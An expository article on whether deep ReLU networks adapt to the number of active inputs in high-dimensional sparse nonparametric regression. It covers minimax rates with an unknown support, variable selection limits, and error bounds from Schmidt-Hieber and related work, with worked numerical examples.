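# Do deep networks adapt to the number of active inputs? Sparse regression and generalisation in high dimensions

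## What it means to adapt to the active inputs

Regression predicts a numerical response from a set of input variables, using earlier observations of both. In some fields the inputs far outnumber the observations. For example, a geneticist may want to predict a trait from gene activity. Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, describe genome-wide studies that collect thousands or millions of measurements on each of hundreds or thousands of subjects. Perhaps only a handful of the genes affect the trait. A statistician who knew which ones could discard the rest and be left with an ordinary regression with few inputs, but nobody knows this in advance. The question is whether a neural network fitted to all the measurements predicts about as well as one fitted to the right handful.

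Statisticians long had reason to doubt that networks could adapt to the active inputs. Feng and Simon note that researchers rarely used neural networks on high-dimensional data, because networks seemed to need far more observations than anyone could collect. Researchers usually chose the lasso, a linear method that sets most coefficients to zero, or sums of one-variable curves. Both miss interactions, in which the effect of one gene depends on the level of another, but which a network can represent easily.

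### The regression problem

Take n observations, each a pair of an input vector x = (x₁, …, x_d) with entries between 0 and 1 and a response y, and suppose that

y = f(x) + noise,

where the noise averages to zero at every x. The number of inputs d is the ambient dimension, and n is the sample size. Sparsity enters as an assumption about f: there is a set S of s inputs, and a function g of s variables, such that f(x) = g(x_S), where x_S keeps only the entries of x that belong to S. With S chosen as small as possible, its members are the active inputs, S is the support, and s is the sparsity level. All other inputs are inactive. In the genetic case d might be 20,000, n might be 300 and s might be 5. Nobody knows S, and nobody assumes a formula for g. Fan and Gu (2022), in *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression*, call this model nonparametric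 sparse regression.

Excess risk measures how far a fitted function f̂ is from the true function f. It is the average of (f̂(x) − f(x))² over a fresh draw of x. The average squared error on a new response, (y − f̂(x))², equals the noise variance plus the excess risk, because the cross term between noise and fitting error averages to zero. No method can remove the noise variance, so methods differ in prediction error only through their excess risk.

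A finite sample gives no information about f between the observed points unless f is restricted, and the standard restriction is smoothness. A function has smoothness β = 1 if its values change by at most a constant times the distance moved, and β = 2 if its slopes do the same. In general, a function has smoothness β = r + t, where r is a whole number and 0 < t ≤ 1, if its partial derivatives of order r differ between any two points by at most a constant times the distance between those points raised to the power t.

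Smoothness makes it possible to say how well any method could do. A method's worst case is its largest expected excess risk over all β-smooth functions, and the minimax rate is the rate at which the smallest worst case among all methods shrinks as n grows. For functions of d inputs, this rate is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which is very slow when d is large. For an oracle, a comparison method that receives only the s active inputs, the rate is of order n^(−2β/(2β+s)). The oracle is the natural benchmark, although its error is not zero because it still has to estimate g from noisy data.

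### Why inactive inputs do damage

The rate is slow because observations become sparse as the number of inputs d grows. If we cut each input's range into ten intervals, the input space has 10^d cells, which is 1,000 for three inputs and 10 billion for ten. A method that estimates f separately in each cell, by averaging the responses there, needs at least a few observations per cell. With n = 10,000, there are about ten per cell when d = 3, but when d = 10, at most one cell in a million contains any. Statisticians call this exponential growth in the number of cells the curse of dimensionality.

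Smoother functions permit coarser cells, but Fan and Gu observe that for any fixed smoothness the minimax error no longer converges to zero once d grows as fast as the logarithm of n. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with n of about 15 million and d of about 200,000. Here d is far larger than the natural logarithm of n, which is between 16 and 17.

A sparse f is constant along every inactive axis. If s = 3, then 1,000 cells are enough for any d, provided that one cuts along the three active axes. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) lists irrelevant, purely noisy dimensions among the reasons data can look high-dimensional yet have a simple structure. But a method has to find that structure, and some methods have no way to do so.

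Nearest-neighbour regression is the simplest case. To predict at a point x, it finds the k observations closest to x and averages their responses. Closeness usually means Euclidean distance, whose square is the sum of squared differences over all d inputs, active or not. Suppose that the inputs are independent and uniform on [0, 1], with d = 1,000 and s = 5. Each input contributes 1/6 on average to the squared distance between two random points, so the five active inputs contribute about 0.8. The 995 inactive inputs contribute about 166, with a standard deviation of about 6. Chance variation in the inactive part is several times larger than the entire active part, so it largely determines which observations are nearest. The selected neighbours therefore have almost arbitrary values on the five active inputs, and their average response is close to the overall mean of y wherever x is.

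*Rule-based Machine Learning Methods for Functional Prediction* describes this sensitivity to irrelevant inputs as a major problem of the method, which has no mechanism for weighting some inputs above others. (Nearest neighbours do benefit when the input vectors themselves lie near a low-dimensional surface, as *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) showed, but independent inactive inputs leave no such surface.)

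### The first layer of a network

A neural network, by contrast, has adjustable weights on its inputs. In a fully connected ReLU network, the first hidden layer consists of m units. Unit k multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, subtracts a constant, and replaces a negative result by zero:

h_k = max(0, a_k1 x₁ + a_k2 x₂ + … + a_kd x_d − v_k).

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer repeats the operation on the previous layer's outputs, and a final weighted sum gives the prediction.

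The weights a_kj form a matrix A with one row per hidden unit and one column per input. Column j holds every weight attached to input x_j, so x_j affects the prediction only through that column. If all m entries of the column are zero, the prediction does not depend on x_j. If the entries are small and the later weights are moderate, the prediction depends on x_j only slightly. A network can also be constant in x_j when column j is not zero, because two hidden units with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel each other.

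The oracle's network has a first-layer matrix with s columns. Inserting d − s columns of zeros at the positions of the inactive inputs gives a network on all d inputs that computes the same function.

### Adaptivity

A method adapts to the active inputs if, given all d inputs and no information about which are active, its worst-case excess risk is still within a small factor of the oracle's. "Small" usually means a constant times some power of log n or log d.

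The usefulness of such a statement depends on the factor. A constant that grows exponentially with d is harmless when d = 5 and n tends to infinity, but it makes the same theorem uninformative when the inputs are 20,000 genes. Fan and Gu raise this objection to the earlier network theory, which held d fixed. The statement's usefulness also depends on what other information the method needs. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, proved near-optimal rates for networks whose number of nonzero weights is matched to the smoothness and the number of variables in the pieces of f. These networks are not given a list of active inputs, but choosing their size this way requires knowing how hard the problem is. In applications, analysts usually use cross-validation instead, fitting networks of several sizes and keeping the one that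 predicts best on held-out data.

### A good network, the best fit and the trained network

Statements that "neural networks adapt" can mean quite different things, and the standard decomposition of error separates them. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of the field, bound the expected excess risk by a sum:

excess risk ≤ approximation error + statistical error + optimisation error.

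The approximation error is the smallest excess risk of any network in the class under study. The statistical error reflects the largest gap, for any network in the class, between the error on the training data and the error on new data. The optimisation error is the amount by which the trained network's training error exceeds the lowest training error in the class.

The weakest claim is that a good network exists, which concerns only the approximation error. Inactive inputs make this claim little harder to prove, because adding columns of zeros to the first weight matrix turns any network on the s active inputs into a network on all d inputs. Some analyses assume the claim. *Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression* (2024), for instance, takes f to be a network in the class, which makes the approximation error zero.

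A stronger claim is that such a network can be found from the data. Theorists usually study the empirical risk minimiser, the network in the class with the lowest training error, and ask whether its excess risk is small. Inactive inputs can increase that risk. With d = 1,000 and s = 5 there are about 8 trillion candidate supports, and some wrong ones will fit the noise well by chance. The problem is worse when d exceeds n. With 300 subjects and 20,000 genes, even a linear function of inactive genes alone can generally match all 300 responses exactly. Low training error then gives no information about the support, so the class must be restricted by a cap on its complexity or by a penalty.

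Feng and Simon penalise the columns of A. In its simplest form, the group lasso, their criterion adds λ times the sum of the column lengths to the training error, where a column's length is the square root of its sum of squares. Their algorithm alternates a gradient step with a shrinking step, which multiplies each column by 1 − γλ/(length of the column), where γ is the step size, and sets the column to zero if that factor is negative. A column therefore stays nonzero only if the gradient steps keep offsetting the shrinkage, and an input that does little for the fit drops out. Plain gradient descent has no shrinking step and hardly ever produces a column of exact zeros.

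The strongest claim, and the one that matters for practice, is that ordinary training, meaning gradient descent from a random start with no penalty designed to remove inputs, finds a good network. Much of the theory does not cover this claim. Jiao and colleagues point out that many analyses set the optimisation error to zero, and that convergence to a point where the gradient vanishes does not bound the distance from the lowest training error. Feng and Simon acknowledge a similar gap in their own work, because their theorems concern the global minimum of the penalised criterion and their algorithm guarantees only a critical point. Schmidt-Hieber includes the gap in his bounds as a term Δ_n, the expected difference in training error between the network a method returns and the best network in the class. He proves that when Δ_n is large, the excess risk is of the same order.

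Even a training error of zero would not show whether a network has adapted to the active inputs. A network with more weights than observations can often fit the data perfectly in many ways, some of which rely on inactive inputs, so adaptation depends on which fit the training procedure reaches. Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *Rejoinder*, his reply to commentators on the earlier paper, acknowledges that Δ_n no longer characterises the risk in this case. He also gives a heuristic argument that perfect fits are harmful when responses are noisy. For a one-input network with a single hidden layer and fixed first-layer weights, stochastic gradient descent started at zero approaches a smooth curve through every data point, and that curve does not converge to f as n grows. He conjectures that the same holds for deep networks, so that some further smoothing is necessary. The argument involves no inactive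 inputs, so a network could fail to match the oracle's rate for reasons unrelated to sparsity.

### Two meanings of "active parameters"

The term "active parameters" has two meanings in the literature. In Schmidt-Hieber's theory, it means the nonzero network weights. The theorems in Eckle and Schmidt-Hieber (2018), *A Comparison of Deep Networks with ReLU Activation Function and Linear Spline-Type Methods*, use it in this sense, but the paper's final simulation uses it for the ten inputs on which the response depends.

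These numbers can differ greatly. The network in that simulation has 15 hidden layers of ten units. With d = 1,000, it has 11,560 weights and shift constants, 10,000 of them in the first-layer matrix, while f has 10 active inputs. The number of active inputs is a property of f and doesn't depend on the fitting method, unlike W, the number of nonzero weights in the fitted network.

The number of nonzero weights in a network and the number of active inputs do not determine each other. A single hidden unit that sums all the inputs has few weights for its input dimension but depends on every input, whereas a wide, dense network with five inputs may have millions of nonzero weights. The only general link is that a network with W nonzero weights can depend on at most W inputs. A theorem about networks with few nonzero weights is therefore not automatically a theorem about functions with few active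 inputs.

### Predicting well and finding the support

Adaptivity concerns prediction error, so a method can be adaptive and still get the support wrong. Suppose two genes have a correlation of 0.99 and only one of them affects the trait, linearly. A network that uses the wrong gene loses about 2 per cent of the variance that the right one explains. Its predictions are almost as accurate, but a biologist who concludes that the selected gene affects the trait is wrong. Missing an active input with a very weak effect also adds little prediction error. A method may also find the support but estimate g poorly, because s is large or there are too few data.

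Evidence that a network identifies the active inputs is therefore only weak evidence that it adapts to their number, and vice versa. *Minimax Theory of Likelihood-Based Deep Learning for Speckle Regression* (2026) includes a simulation with n = 4,000 and d = 400 in which only the first six inputs affect the response, and those six receive the largest learned selection weights. This ranking supports a claim about identification, but showing adaptivity would require comparing the network's excess risk with an oracle's. Feng and Simon prove both a bound on excess risk and a guarantee that the weights on irrelevant inputs shrink towards zero as n grows. The second result does not establish exact identification, because some of those weights may remain above zero at any given n, and the penalty that removes inactive inputs can also remove an active input with a small effect.

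## The best error any method can reach when few inputs matter

The oracle has an error of order n^(−2β/(2β+s)), but it uses a list of the active inputs, which nobody has in practice. A fairer standard for a network is the smallest worst-case error among methods that are given all d inputs without this list. Statisticians have worked out how this error depends on n, d, s and β, and it is often only modestly larger than the oracle's.

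### The rate without sparsity

The oracle's exponent comes from Stone (1982), who proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* that the best possible root-mean-square error for a β-smooth function of d inputs is of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). Squaring this gives an excess risk of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Averaging the responses within cells shows where the exponent comes from when β ≤ 1 (smoother functions need a local polynomial in each cell). In a cell of width h, f varies by about h^β, so the squared bias is of order h^(2β). Each cell holds about n·h^d observations, so the variance from noise is of order 1/(n·h^d). Narrower cells lower the bias but raise the variance, and the two balance when h^(2β+d) = 1/n, which makes both of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

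### The rate with an unknown support

Yang and Tokdar (2015), in *Minimax-Optimal Nonparametric Regression in High Dimensions*, derived the minimax rate for functions that depend on s of the d inputs when nobody knows which. Up to constants, the smallest worst-case excess risk is

n^(−2β/(2β+s)) + s·log(d/s)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. The first term is the oracle's error, the cost of estimating g when the support is known. The second is the cost of finding the support, and it is the only place where d appears. Since d enters through its logarithm, the number of inputs can far exceed the number of observations before the search becomes expensive.

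The theorem assumes normally distributed noise and a bound on the size of f and its derivatives. The inputs must have a joint density on the unit cube that has a finite maximum and stays above some positive level on a smaller cube around the centre. This lower limit excludes inputs that lie on a low-dimensional surface, for which other rates hold.

The upper limit on the density makes the theorem best suited to nearly independent inputs, because even mild correlations can make the joint density very large at its peak. Suppose that 10,000 genes form 5,000 independent pairs, and that a mild correlation within each pair raises the pair's density to 1.1 at its peak. The joint density then peaks at 1.1^5000, or about 10^207, and the upper bound in Yang and Tokdar's proof is proportional to this peak. A finer proof could probably avoid this factor, because the distance between two functions with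 s active inputs each involves at most 2s inputs.

### Why the search costs s·log(d/s)/n

To isolate the second term, suppose that g is known and symmetric in its s arguments, and that only the support is unknown. There are M = d!/(s!(d−s)!) candidate supports, and each gives one candidate function. The natural method picks the candidate with the lowest training error.

Consider a wrong candidate at root-mean-square distance δ from f over the observed inputs. On average, its training error exceeds that of f by δ². The noise shifts this difference by a random amount with standard deviation 2σδ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Among M standard normal variables the largest is about √(2 log M), so the most favourable shift is about 2σδ·√(2 log M/n). A wrong candidate can therefore win only if

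δ² < 2σδ·√(2 log M/n), that is, δ² < 8σ²·log M/n.

So the error from choosing the wrong support is at most of order σ²·log M/n. This is the second term of the rate, because log M lies between s·log(d/s) and s·log(d/s) + s.

That argument gives an upper limit on the error of one method. To show that no method does better, Yang and Tokdar count how many functions can be chosen from the class so that every two are at least ε apart. With n observations, a method can reliably tell apart only about exp(nε²/σ²) such functions. The minimax risk is therefore of order ε², where ε is the separation at which the logarithm of the count equals nε²/σ².

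When the support is known, this logarithm is of order (1/ε)^(s/β), and solving for ε² gives n^(−2β/(2β+s)). When it is unknown, the count is about M times larger, which adds log M to the logarithm and produces the search term. Yang and Tokdar build their functions from small bumps that average to zero along every active axis. Under uniform inputs, this makes functions with different supports uncorrelated, so they are well apart.

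### A worked example

With β = 2, s = 5, n = 1,000, d = 10,000 and all constants set to one, the known-support term is 1000^(−4/9), about 0.046. The search term is 5·log(2000)/1000, about 0.038, even though there are about 8 × 10^17 possible supports.

Without sparsity the rate would be 1000^(−4/10004), which is about 1. If f takes values between −1 and 1, predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of at most 1, so a method that achieves this rate may do no better than that. Reducing the rate to 0.046 would take a sample size with more than 3,300 digits.

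The table varies the example while keeping β = 2. Its last row describes a genetic study with 300 subjects and 20,000 genes, five of which matter.

| n | d | s | Known-support term | Search term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.139 | 0.069 | 0.208 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.0060 | 0.0004 | 0.0064 |
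| 300 | 20,000 | 5 | 0.079 | 0.138 | 0.217 |

Multiplying the number of inputs d by 100 raises the error less than doubling the number of active inputs s. More data nearly eliminate the error from searching for the active inputs, which falls like 1/n, while the known-support term falls more slowly. In the genetic study, however, the search error is larger than the estimation error, and their sum is almost three times the oracle's error. If log d grows faster than n^(s/(2β+s)), the ratio of this sum to the oracle's error grows without limit, and no method can adapt to the active inputs.

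These figures show only orders of magnitude. The constants in Yang and Tokdar's theorem depend on s and β, so the third row is less comparable with the first than it appears. *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (Zhu, 2021) showed that, even for a single input, the classical rate understates the error in small samples. That rate applies only once n exceeds β^(2β+1), which is 32 for β = 2 and 262,144 for β = 4.

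### How many inputs can matter

The first term, n^(−2β/(2β+s)), also limits s, because it approaches a positive constant instead of zero if s grows in proportion to log n. Yang and Tokdar conclude that s must be much smaller than log n, which is only 6.9 for n = 1,000. Sparsity therefore removes the curse of dimensionality only for the inactive inputs.

More inputs can matter if f has further structure. In *Minimaxity and Efficiency in Exponential Family Regression*, Li, Yi and Neykov recount Raskutti and colleagues' result for sums of s one-variable functions. For these sums, the rate is s·n^(−2β/(2β+1)) + s·log(d/s)/n, and s no longer appears in the exponent.

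Yang and Tokdar extend this to sums of functions that each involve a few interacting inputs, provided no input appears in too many of the functions. Suppose n = 100,000, β = 2 and 20 inputs are active. The known-support term is about 0.15 if the inputs interact freely, but ten times n^(−2/3), or about 0.005, if they interact only within ten separate pairs.

### When a method can identify the support

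A biologist may want to know which genes are active as well as make good predictions. Comminges and Dalalyan (2012), in *Tight conditions for consistency of variable selection*, asked when it is possible to identify the active inputs with probability tending to one. They define the relevance of an input x_j as the mean squared difference between f and its average over x_j, and require every active input to have relevance at least κ. Otherwise, an active input's effect could be too small to detect in any sample.

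If s stays fixed, recovery is possible when log d is below a certain multiple of n and impossible when it is above a larger multiple. Apart from the constants, this is the same condition as in linear regression. If s grows, s + log log d must be small compared with log n. When d is polynomial in n, s can therefore be at most a constant times log n. In linear regression, by contrast, s can be nearly as large as n.

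Comminges and Dalalyan proved that the growing-s condition is both sufficient and necessary for recovery in an idealised model where f is observed with noise at every point. For ordinary regression with growing s, they proved that a similar condition is sufficient, but not that every part of it is necessary.

Their procedure for the idealised model expands f in sines and cosines. An input x_j is inactive exactly when every wave that varies along its axis has coefficient zero. For each set of at most s inputs that includes x_j, the procedure adds up the squared estimated coefficients of the waves that involve x_j and no inputs outside the set, subtracts the part expected from noise, and compares the result with a threshold. The number of waves to check grows exponentially with s, so s can be no larger than about log n.

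The smallest relevance that any method can reliably detect is of order

(log(d/s)/n²)^(2β/(4β+s)) or s·log(d/s)/n, whichever is larger.

In the worked example, these are about 0.027 and 0.038. If one of the five active inputs has a relevance of only 0.01, no method can reliably find it, but when the inputs are independent, omitting it adds only 0.01 to the smallest attainable excess risk.

Conversely, Comminges and Dalalyan point out that when s is a small multiple of log n, a method may recover the support while the error of estimating g, even with the support known, does not tend to zero. (They note that recovery can still be useful, because researchers can then collect further data on the relevant inputs alone.)

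*Variable Selection Consistency of Gaussian Process Regression* (Jiang and Tokdar, 2019) examines whether an accurate estimate of f must also select the right inputs. Any function that ignores an active input stays at least a fixed distance from f, so an estimate that converges to f must eventually include every active input. But a function that varies slightly with an inactive input can be arbitrarily close to f, so accuracy alone does not rule out false positives.

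Their proof rules out false positives differently. Including an extra input slows estimation, provided that f has limited smoothness, so the Bayesian method they study comes to favour the smaller set. They prove recovery for fixed s, independent normal inputs with equal variance, and log d at most of order n^(s/(2β+s)). Beyond this same limit on log d, the error added by searching for the active inputs exceeds the oracle's error.

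### Reaching the bound

The most direct way to reach the minimax rate is to fit a suitable smooth function on every possible support and compare the fits. In the worked example, this would take about 26,000 years on a computer that fitted a million supports per second.

Yang and Tokdar also prove that a Bayesian method comes close to the rate. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Sampling from the prior starts with choosing a small random set of inputs, including each with probability 1/d and capping the total. The next step is to draw a smooth random function of those inputs, with a random scale that determines how fast the function varies. Updating on the data with Bayes' rule then gives more probability to the sets of inputs and scales that better explain the responses. The analyst must choose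 the cap but doesn't need to know s or β.

The resulting error matches the minimax rate up to powers of log n, but these logarithmic factors can be large. With a cap of five inputs, the bound on the squared error includes a factor of (log n)^6, which is about 109,000 at n = 1,000. The theorem describes how the error falls as n tends to infinity and gives no useful guarantee for the worked example. It also does not bound the time needed to compute the posterior distribution.

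Practitioners usually take a shortcut called automatic relevance determination, which Cai (2026) reviews in *Sparsity by Default*. It gives each input its own lengthscale ℓ_j and makes the correlation between the function's values at two points x and x′

exp(−½·Σ_j (x_j − x′_j)²/ℓ_j²).

A very large lengthscale ℓ_j makes the fitted function almost constant in x_j. The analyst chooses the lengthscales that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed responses averaged over the prior on functions. In Cai's illustration, with 120 observations and two inputs, the lengthscale was about 1.7 for the active input and about 140 for the inactive one.

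David MacKay first developed the idea for neural networks, with a separate penalty on the weights leaving each input. The penalties shrink the weights of inactive inputs close to zero, but not exactly to zero. According to Cai, the known guarantees of support recovery in high dimensions apply to priors that select inputs explicitly, and the theory for the version without explicit selection remains open.

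### Faster methods for a moderate number of inputs

Other statisticians looked for procedures that avoid the search over subsets. Lafferty and Wasserman (2008), in *Rodeo*, estimate f at one point x by fitting a linear function to nearby observations, with a separate bandwidth for each input. The bandwidth determines how near an observation must be along that axis to count. All bandwidths start large. If a small change in one bandwidth alters the estimate by more than noise would explain, the algorithm shrinks that bandwidth and tests again. Otherwise, the bandwidth stays fixed. Inactive inputs keep their wide bandwidths, so the fit averages over them.

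For β = 2 the squared error at x is of order n^(−4/(4+s)+ε) for any ε > 0, which is almost the oracle's rate. The theorem requires a fixed s, uniform inputs and d of order at most log n/log log n. The computing time grows like d^4. A run with 20 inputs took 73 seconds on a laptop of the time, and a run with 10,000 inputs would take about 6 × 10^10 times as long.

In *Selection of variables and dimension reduction in high-dimensional non-parametric regression*, Bertin and Lecué (2008) first fit a linear function near x with a lasso penalty and keep the inputs whose slopes are not zero. They then fit a local polynomial in those inputs alone. This method attains the rate n^(−2β/(2β+s)) at x for any β > 1, without the extra ε, and allows d to grow like log n.

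Rodeo detects curvature, so it can fail to separate active from inactive inputs when f is linear. Lafferty and Wasserman suggest running a lasso first and applying Rodeo to the residuals. Bertin and Lecué's method detects slopes, so it needs f to have a sufficiently steep slope at x in every active input. It would miss the term (x₁ − ½)² at x₁ = ½, where the slope is zero.

Lafferty and Wasserman tested a greedy variant of Rodeo on a function that contains this term, four linear effects and five inactive inputs. The variant picked x₁ immediately after the four linear inputs in 72 of 100 runs. Least angle regression, a linear method closely related to the lasso, does so about a quarter of the time, because x₁ is uncorrelated with the response.

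Both theorems restrict d so severely because the methods begin with a neighbourhood in all d inputs. With n = 1,000 uniformly distributed observations and d = 10, a box covering half the range of every input contains only about one observation. The minimax theory, by contrast, allows d to grow almost exponentially with n.

Researchers still study two-step methods. In *Optimal minimization of an unknown function in a nonparametric multivariate regression model*, Adam, Giulini and Lévy-Leduc (2026) first select the active inputs, then use local polynomials to estimate the minimum of f and its location. They reach the rates possible when the active inputs are known, up to a power of a logarithm, but not for estimating f as a whole.

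The minimax rate is the best rate that any function of the data can achieve, however long that function takes to compute. Comminges and Dalalyan deliberately left computing time out of their analysis. The rate is a standard for judging a network's error, but a fast algorithm may not be able to meet it, because finding the support can be computationally hard. The rate also doesn't involve any property of networks, so separate proofs are needed to show that a class of networks contains a good enough approximation to f, and that fitting it to all d inputs adds no more than s·log(d/s)/n to the error.

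## Error rates for neural networks with a fixed number of inputs

Statisticians have proved that, for a fixed number of inputs d, networks can reach the oracle's rate up to powers of log n. The best-known result is Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, which the *Annals of Statistics* published in 2020 with comments and a reply. The theorem covers many functions besides those with few active inputs, but it does not specify how its constants depend on d. The steps of the proof show more precisely how much inactive inputs add to the error bound.

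### Schmidt-Hieber's theorem

The theorem concerns functions built in stages,

f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g_1 ∘ g_0,

where each g_i takes the outputs of the previous stage as its inputs. A stage may have many outputs, but each output depends on at most t_i variables and has smoothness β_i. One of Schmidt-Hieber's examples has the form f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = h(u(x₃), v(x₂)), with t₀ = 1 in the first stage and t₁ = 2 in the second. Here x₁ is an inactive input.

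A rough later stage makes the earlier ones harder to estimate. The square root, for example, turns an error of 0.0001 near zero into an error of 0.01. The theorem therefore uses an effective smoothness β_i*, which is β_i multiplied by min(β_k, 1) for every later stage k. The hardest stage determines the rate:

φ_n = max over i of n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)).

The networks are ReLU networks with L hidden layers, weights and shift constants between −1 and 1, and a bounded output. Three further conditions fix their size:

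- L is at least a certain multiple of log n and at most of order nφ_n.
- Every hidden layer has at least of order nφ_n units.
- The number of nonzero weights W, which here includes the shift constants, is of order nφ_n·log n.

Suppose the noise is standard normal and a method returns a network from this class. If the network's expected training error is within order φ_n·L·log²n of the lowest in the class, its excess risk is also at most of that order, which is φ_n·log³n when L is of order log n. Schmidt-Hieber proves that, under mild conditions, no method has a worst-case error of smaller order than φ_n. He suspects that the extra logarithmic factors come from the proof, not the networks.

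Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023), in *Correction to "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"*, changed the depth condition but not the rate. The original required L to be at least the sum over stages of log₂(4·max(t_i, β_i))·log₂n. The correction multiplies each term by (β_i + t_i)/(2β_i* + t_i). For a single stage this factor is below one, so the minimum depth falls, for example from 44 layers to 34 when β = 2, t = 5 and n = 1,000. The factor exceeds one for a stage followed by sufficiently rough functions, where the original depth was too small for the proof to work. The correction also adds that the theorem's constants depend on the constants hidden in the size conditions.

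### Functions with s active inputs

A function with s active inputs is the simplest member of the class. It has one stage, whose single output depends on t₀ = s variables, so that

φ_n = n^(−2β/(2β+s)).

The exponent contains s instead of d, and for fixed d the network matches the oracle's rate up to a factor of log³n. This upper bound holds for any distribution of the inputs on the unit cube, so it covers strongly correlated genes, for which Yang and Tokdar's upper bound can become useless.

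However, the logarithms are large enough to matter. At n = 1,000, log³n is about 330. With β = 2, s = 5 and all constants set to one, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 700 million.

Further stages can also reduce the effect of the number of active inputs on the error rate. Suppose f has eight active inputs and β = 2. If they interact freely, the rate is n^(−1/3), or 0.1 at n = 1,000. If f combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, every stage has t = 2 and the rate is n^(−2/3), or 0.01. Some other methods cannot exploit such structure. For f(x) = h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness α ≤ 1, networks reach n^(−2α/(2α+1)) up to logarithmic factors, but Schmidt-Hieber proves that estimators based on wavelets, which add up localised waves, can do no better than n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

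### Approximating g with a small network

The first half of the proof bounds the approximation error. Let g be the function of the s active inputs, and divide the s-dimensional unit cube into about N small cubes. Each has sides of length about N^(−1/s), so a Taylor polynomial approximates g inside it with an error of order N^(−β/s).

The network has to multiply to evaluate these polynomials, but a ReLU network can compute only piecewise linear functions, so it has to approximate the products. A deep network can approximate the square function very closely with few units, and squares give products through xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. With a depth of order m, the multiplication error is of order 2^(−m).

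The whole network then has on the order of N·m nonzero weights, and its error is of order N·2^(−m) + N^(−β/s). If we choose N of order n^(s/(2β+s)) and m close to log₂n, the squared error is of order n^(−2β/(2β+s)). In the worked example, with n = 1,000, β = 2 and s = 5, this gives about 46 cubes and 320 weights if we set the constants to one.

Adding columns of zeros to the first weight matrix extends the network to all d inputs. If the network is shallower than the prescribed depth L, the proof adds layers that copy the inputs. These layers need to copy only the active inputs, which takes s nonzero weights per layer, and d then has no effect on the approximation. Schmidt-Hieber's general rule for this step instead uses d nonzero weights per added layer, so with 10,000 inputs a single added layer would far exceed the limit of 320.

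However, the constants grow quickly with s. The proof's upper limit on the number of weights is 141·(s + β + 1)^(s+3)·N·(m + 6), where N must be at least (β + 1)^s. For s = 5 and β = 2, this limit is at least 4 trillion. Schmidt-Hieber did not try to keep the constants small, and a good network may need far fewer weights, but the proof gives no useful guarantee for samples of realistic size.

### How d enters the estimation error

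The second half of the proof bounds the error from choosing a network using noisy data, which depends on how many clearly different functions the class contains. To count them, Schmidt-Hieber rounds every weight to a fine grid and counts the ways to place W nonzero weights in the network. At most W units in any hidden layer can matter, so the first weight matrix has at most about d·W relevant positions. Multiplying d by ten therefore multiplies the number of placements by at most 10^W, which adds at most W·log 10 to the logarithm of the count.

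The resulting estimation error is of order

(W + 1)·[log n + L·log(W + 1) + log d]/n.

The number of inputs appears only in the last logarithm. Inserting W of order nφ_n·log n and L of order log n, and adding the approximation error, gives a bound on the excess risk of order

φ_n·log n·(log²n + log d).

The hidden constant depends on s, β and the bounds on f and its derivatives, but not on d. This version is not in the published theorem, but it follows from the two halves of the proof when f has a single stage.

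If d = n^a for a fixed a, then log d = a·log n. This is small compared with log²n, so the rate remains φ_n·log³n. For n = 1,000 and a million inputs, log²n is about 48 and log d is about 14. In this sense the theory already allows more inputs than observations.

The dependence on d is still worse than necessary. The minimax rate contains the search term s·log(d/s)/n, whereas here log d is multiplied by W/n. For n = 1,000 and d = 10,000, with constants set to one, these terms are 0.038 and about 2.9. The larger term arises because every nonzero weight in the first layer may attach to a different input, so the bound counts the choice of an input up to W times. For networks restricted to at most s inputs, the set of inputs would need to be counted only once, which is one reason to use penalties that select inputs.

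### Networks without sparse weights

Minimising the training error over all placements of W nonzero weights is impractical, so it matters whether the theorem needs this form of sparsity. *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality* (Bauer and Kohler, 2019) obtains a similar rate with a fixed pattern of connections and a smooth S-shaped activation function instead of the ReLU. The result covers functions of a few weighted sums of the inputs, and functions built from these in stages. A function with s active inputs is the special case in which each weighted sum is a single input, and its rate is n^(−2β/(2β+s)) up to logarithmic factors.

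The network for this case has two hidden layers. Each of the M units in the second layer has its own group of 4s units in the first layer, and every first-layer unit receives all d inputs. The network has M·(4s·(d + 2) + 2) + 1 weights, where M is of order n^(s/(2β+s)). This number is nearly proportional to d. It is about 9.4 million in the worked example with 10,000 inputs, again with the constant set to one.

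Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, remove all restrictions on connections. They prove the rate n^(−2β/(2β+s))·log⁶n for β ≥ 1 and fully connected ReLU networks, in which the analyst chooses only the width and the depth. The network can have a depth of order log n and a width of order n^(s/(4β+2s)), or a constant width and a depth of order n^(s/(4β+2s))·log n.

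The wide version works because a layer with r units has about r² connections to the next layer, so about √N units per layer are enough to store the Taylor coefficients for N cubes. The network first locates the input in a coarse grid of √N cubes and then in a finer grid inside the coarse cube. Since nearly all the connections carry information, setting most of them to zero has no benefit.

Kohler and Langer point out that their rate does not depend on the number of inputs d, but this is true only when d is fixed. A first layer of width r has r·(d + 1) weights and shift constants, and in standard bounds for fully connected networks, the estimation error is about (number of weights × depth)/n, up to logarithms. For the wide network, the first layer therefore dominates the bound unless d is at most of order n^(s/(4β+2s)). With β = 2 and s = 5, this is n^(5/18), or about 25 for n = 100,000. For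 these values of β and s, the bound converges to zero only if d grows more slowly than n^(13/18).

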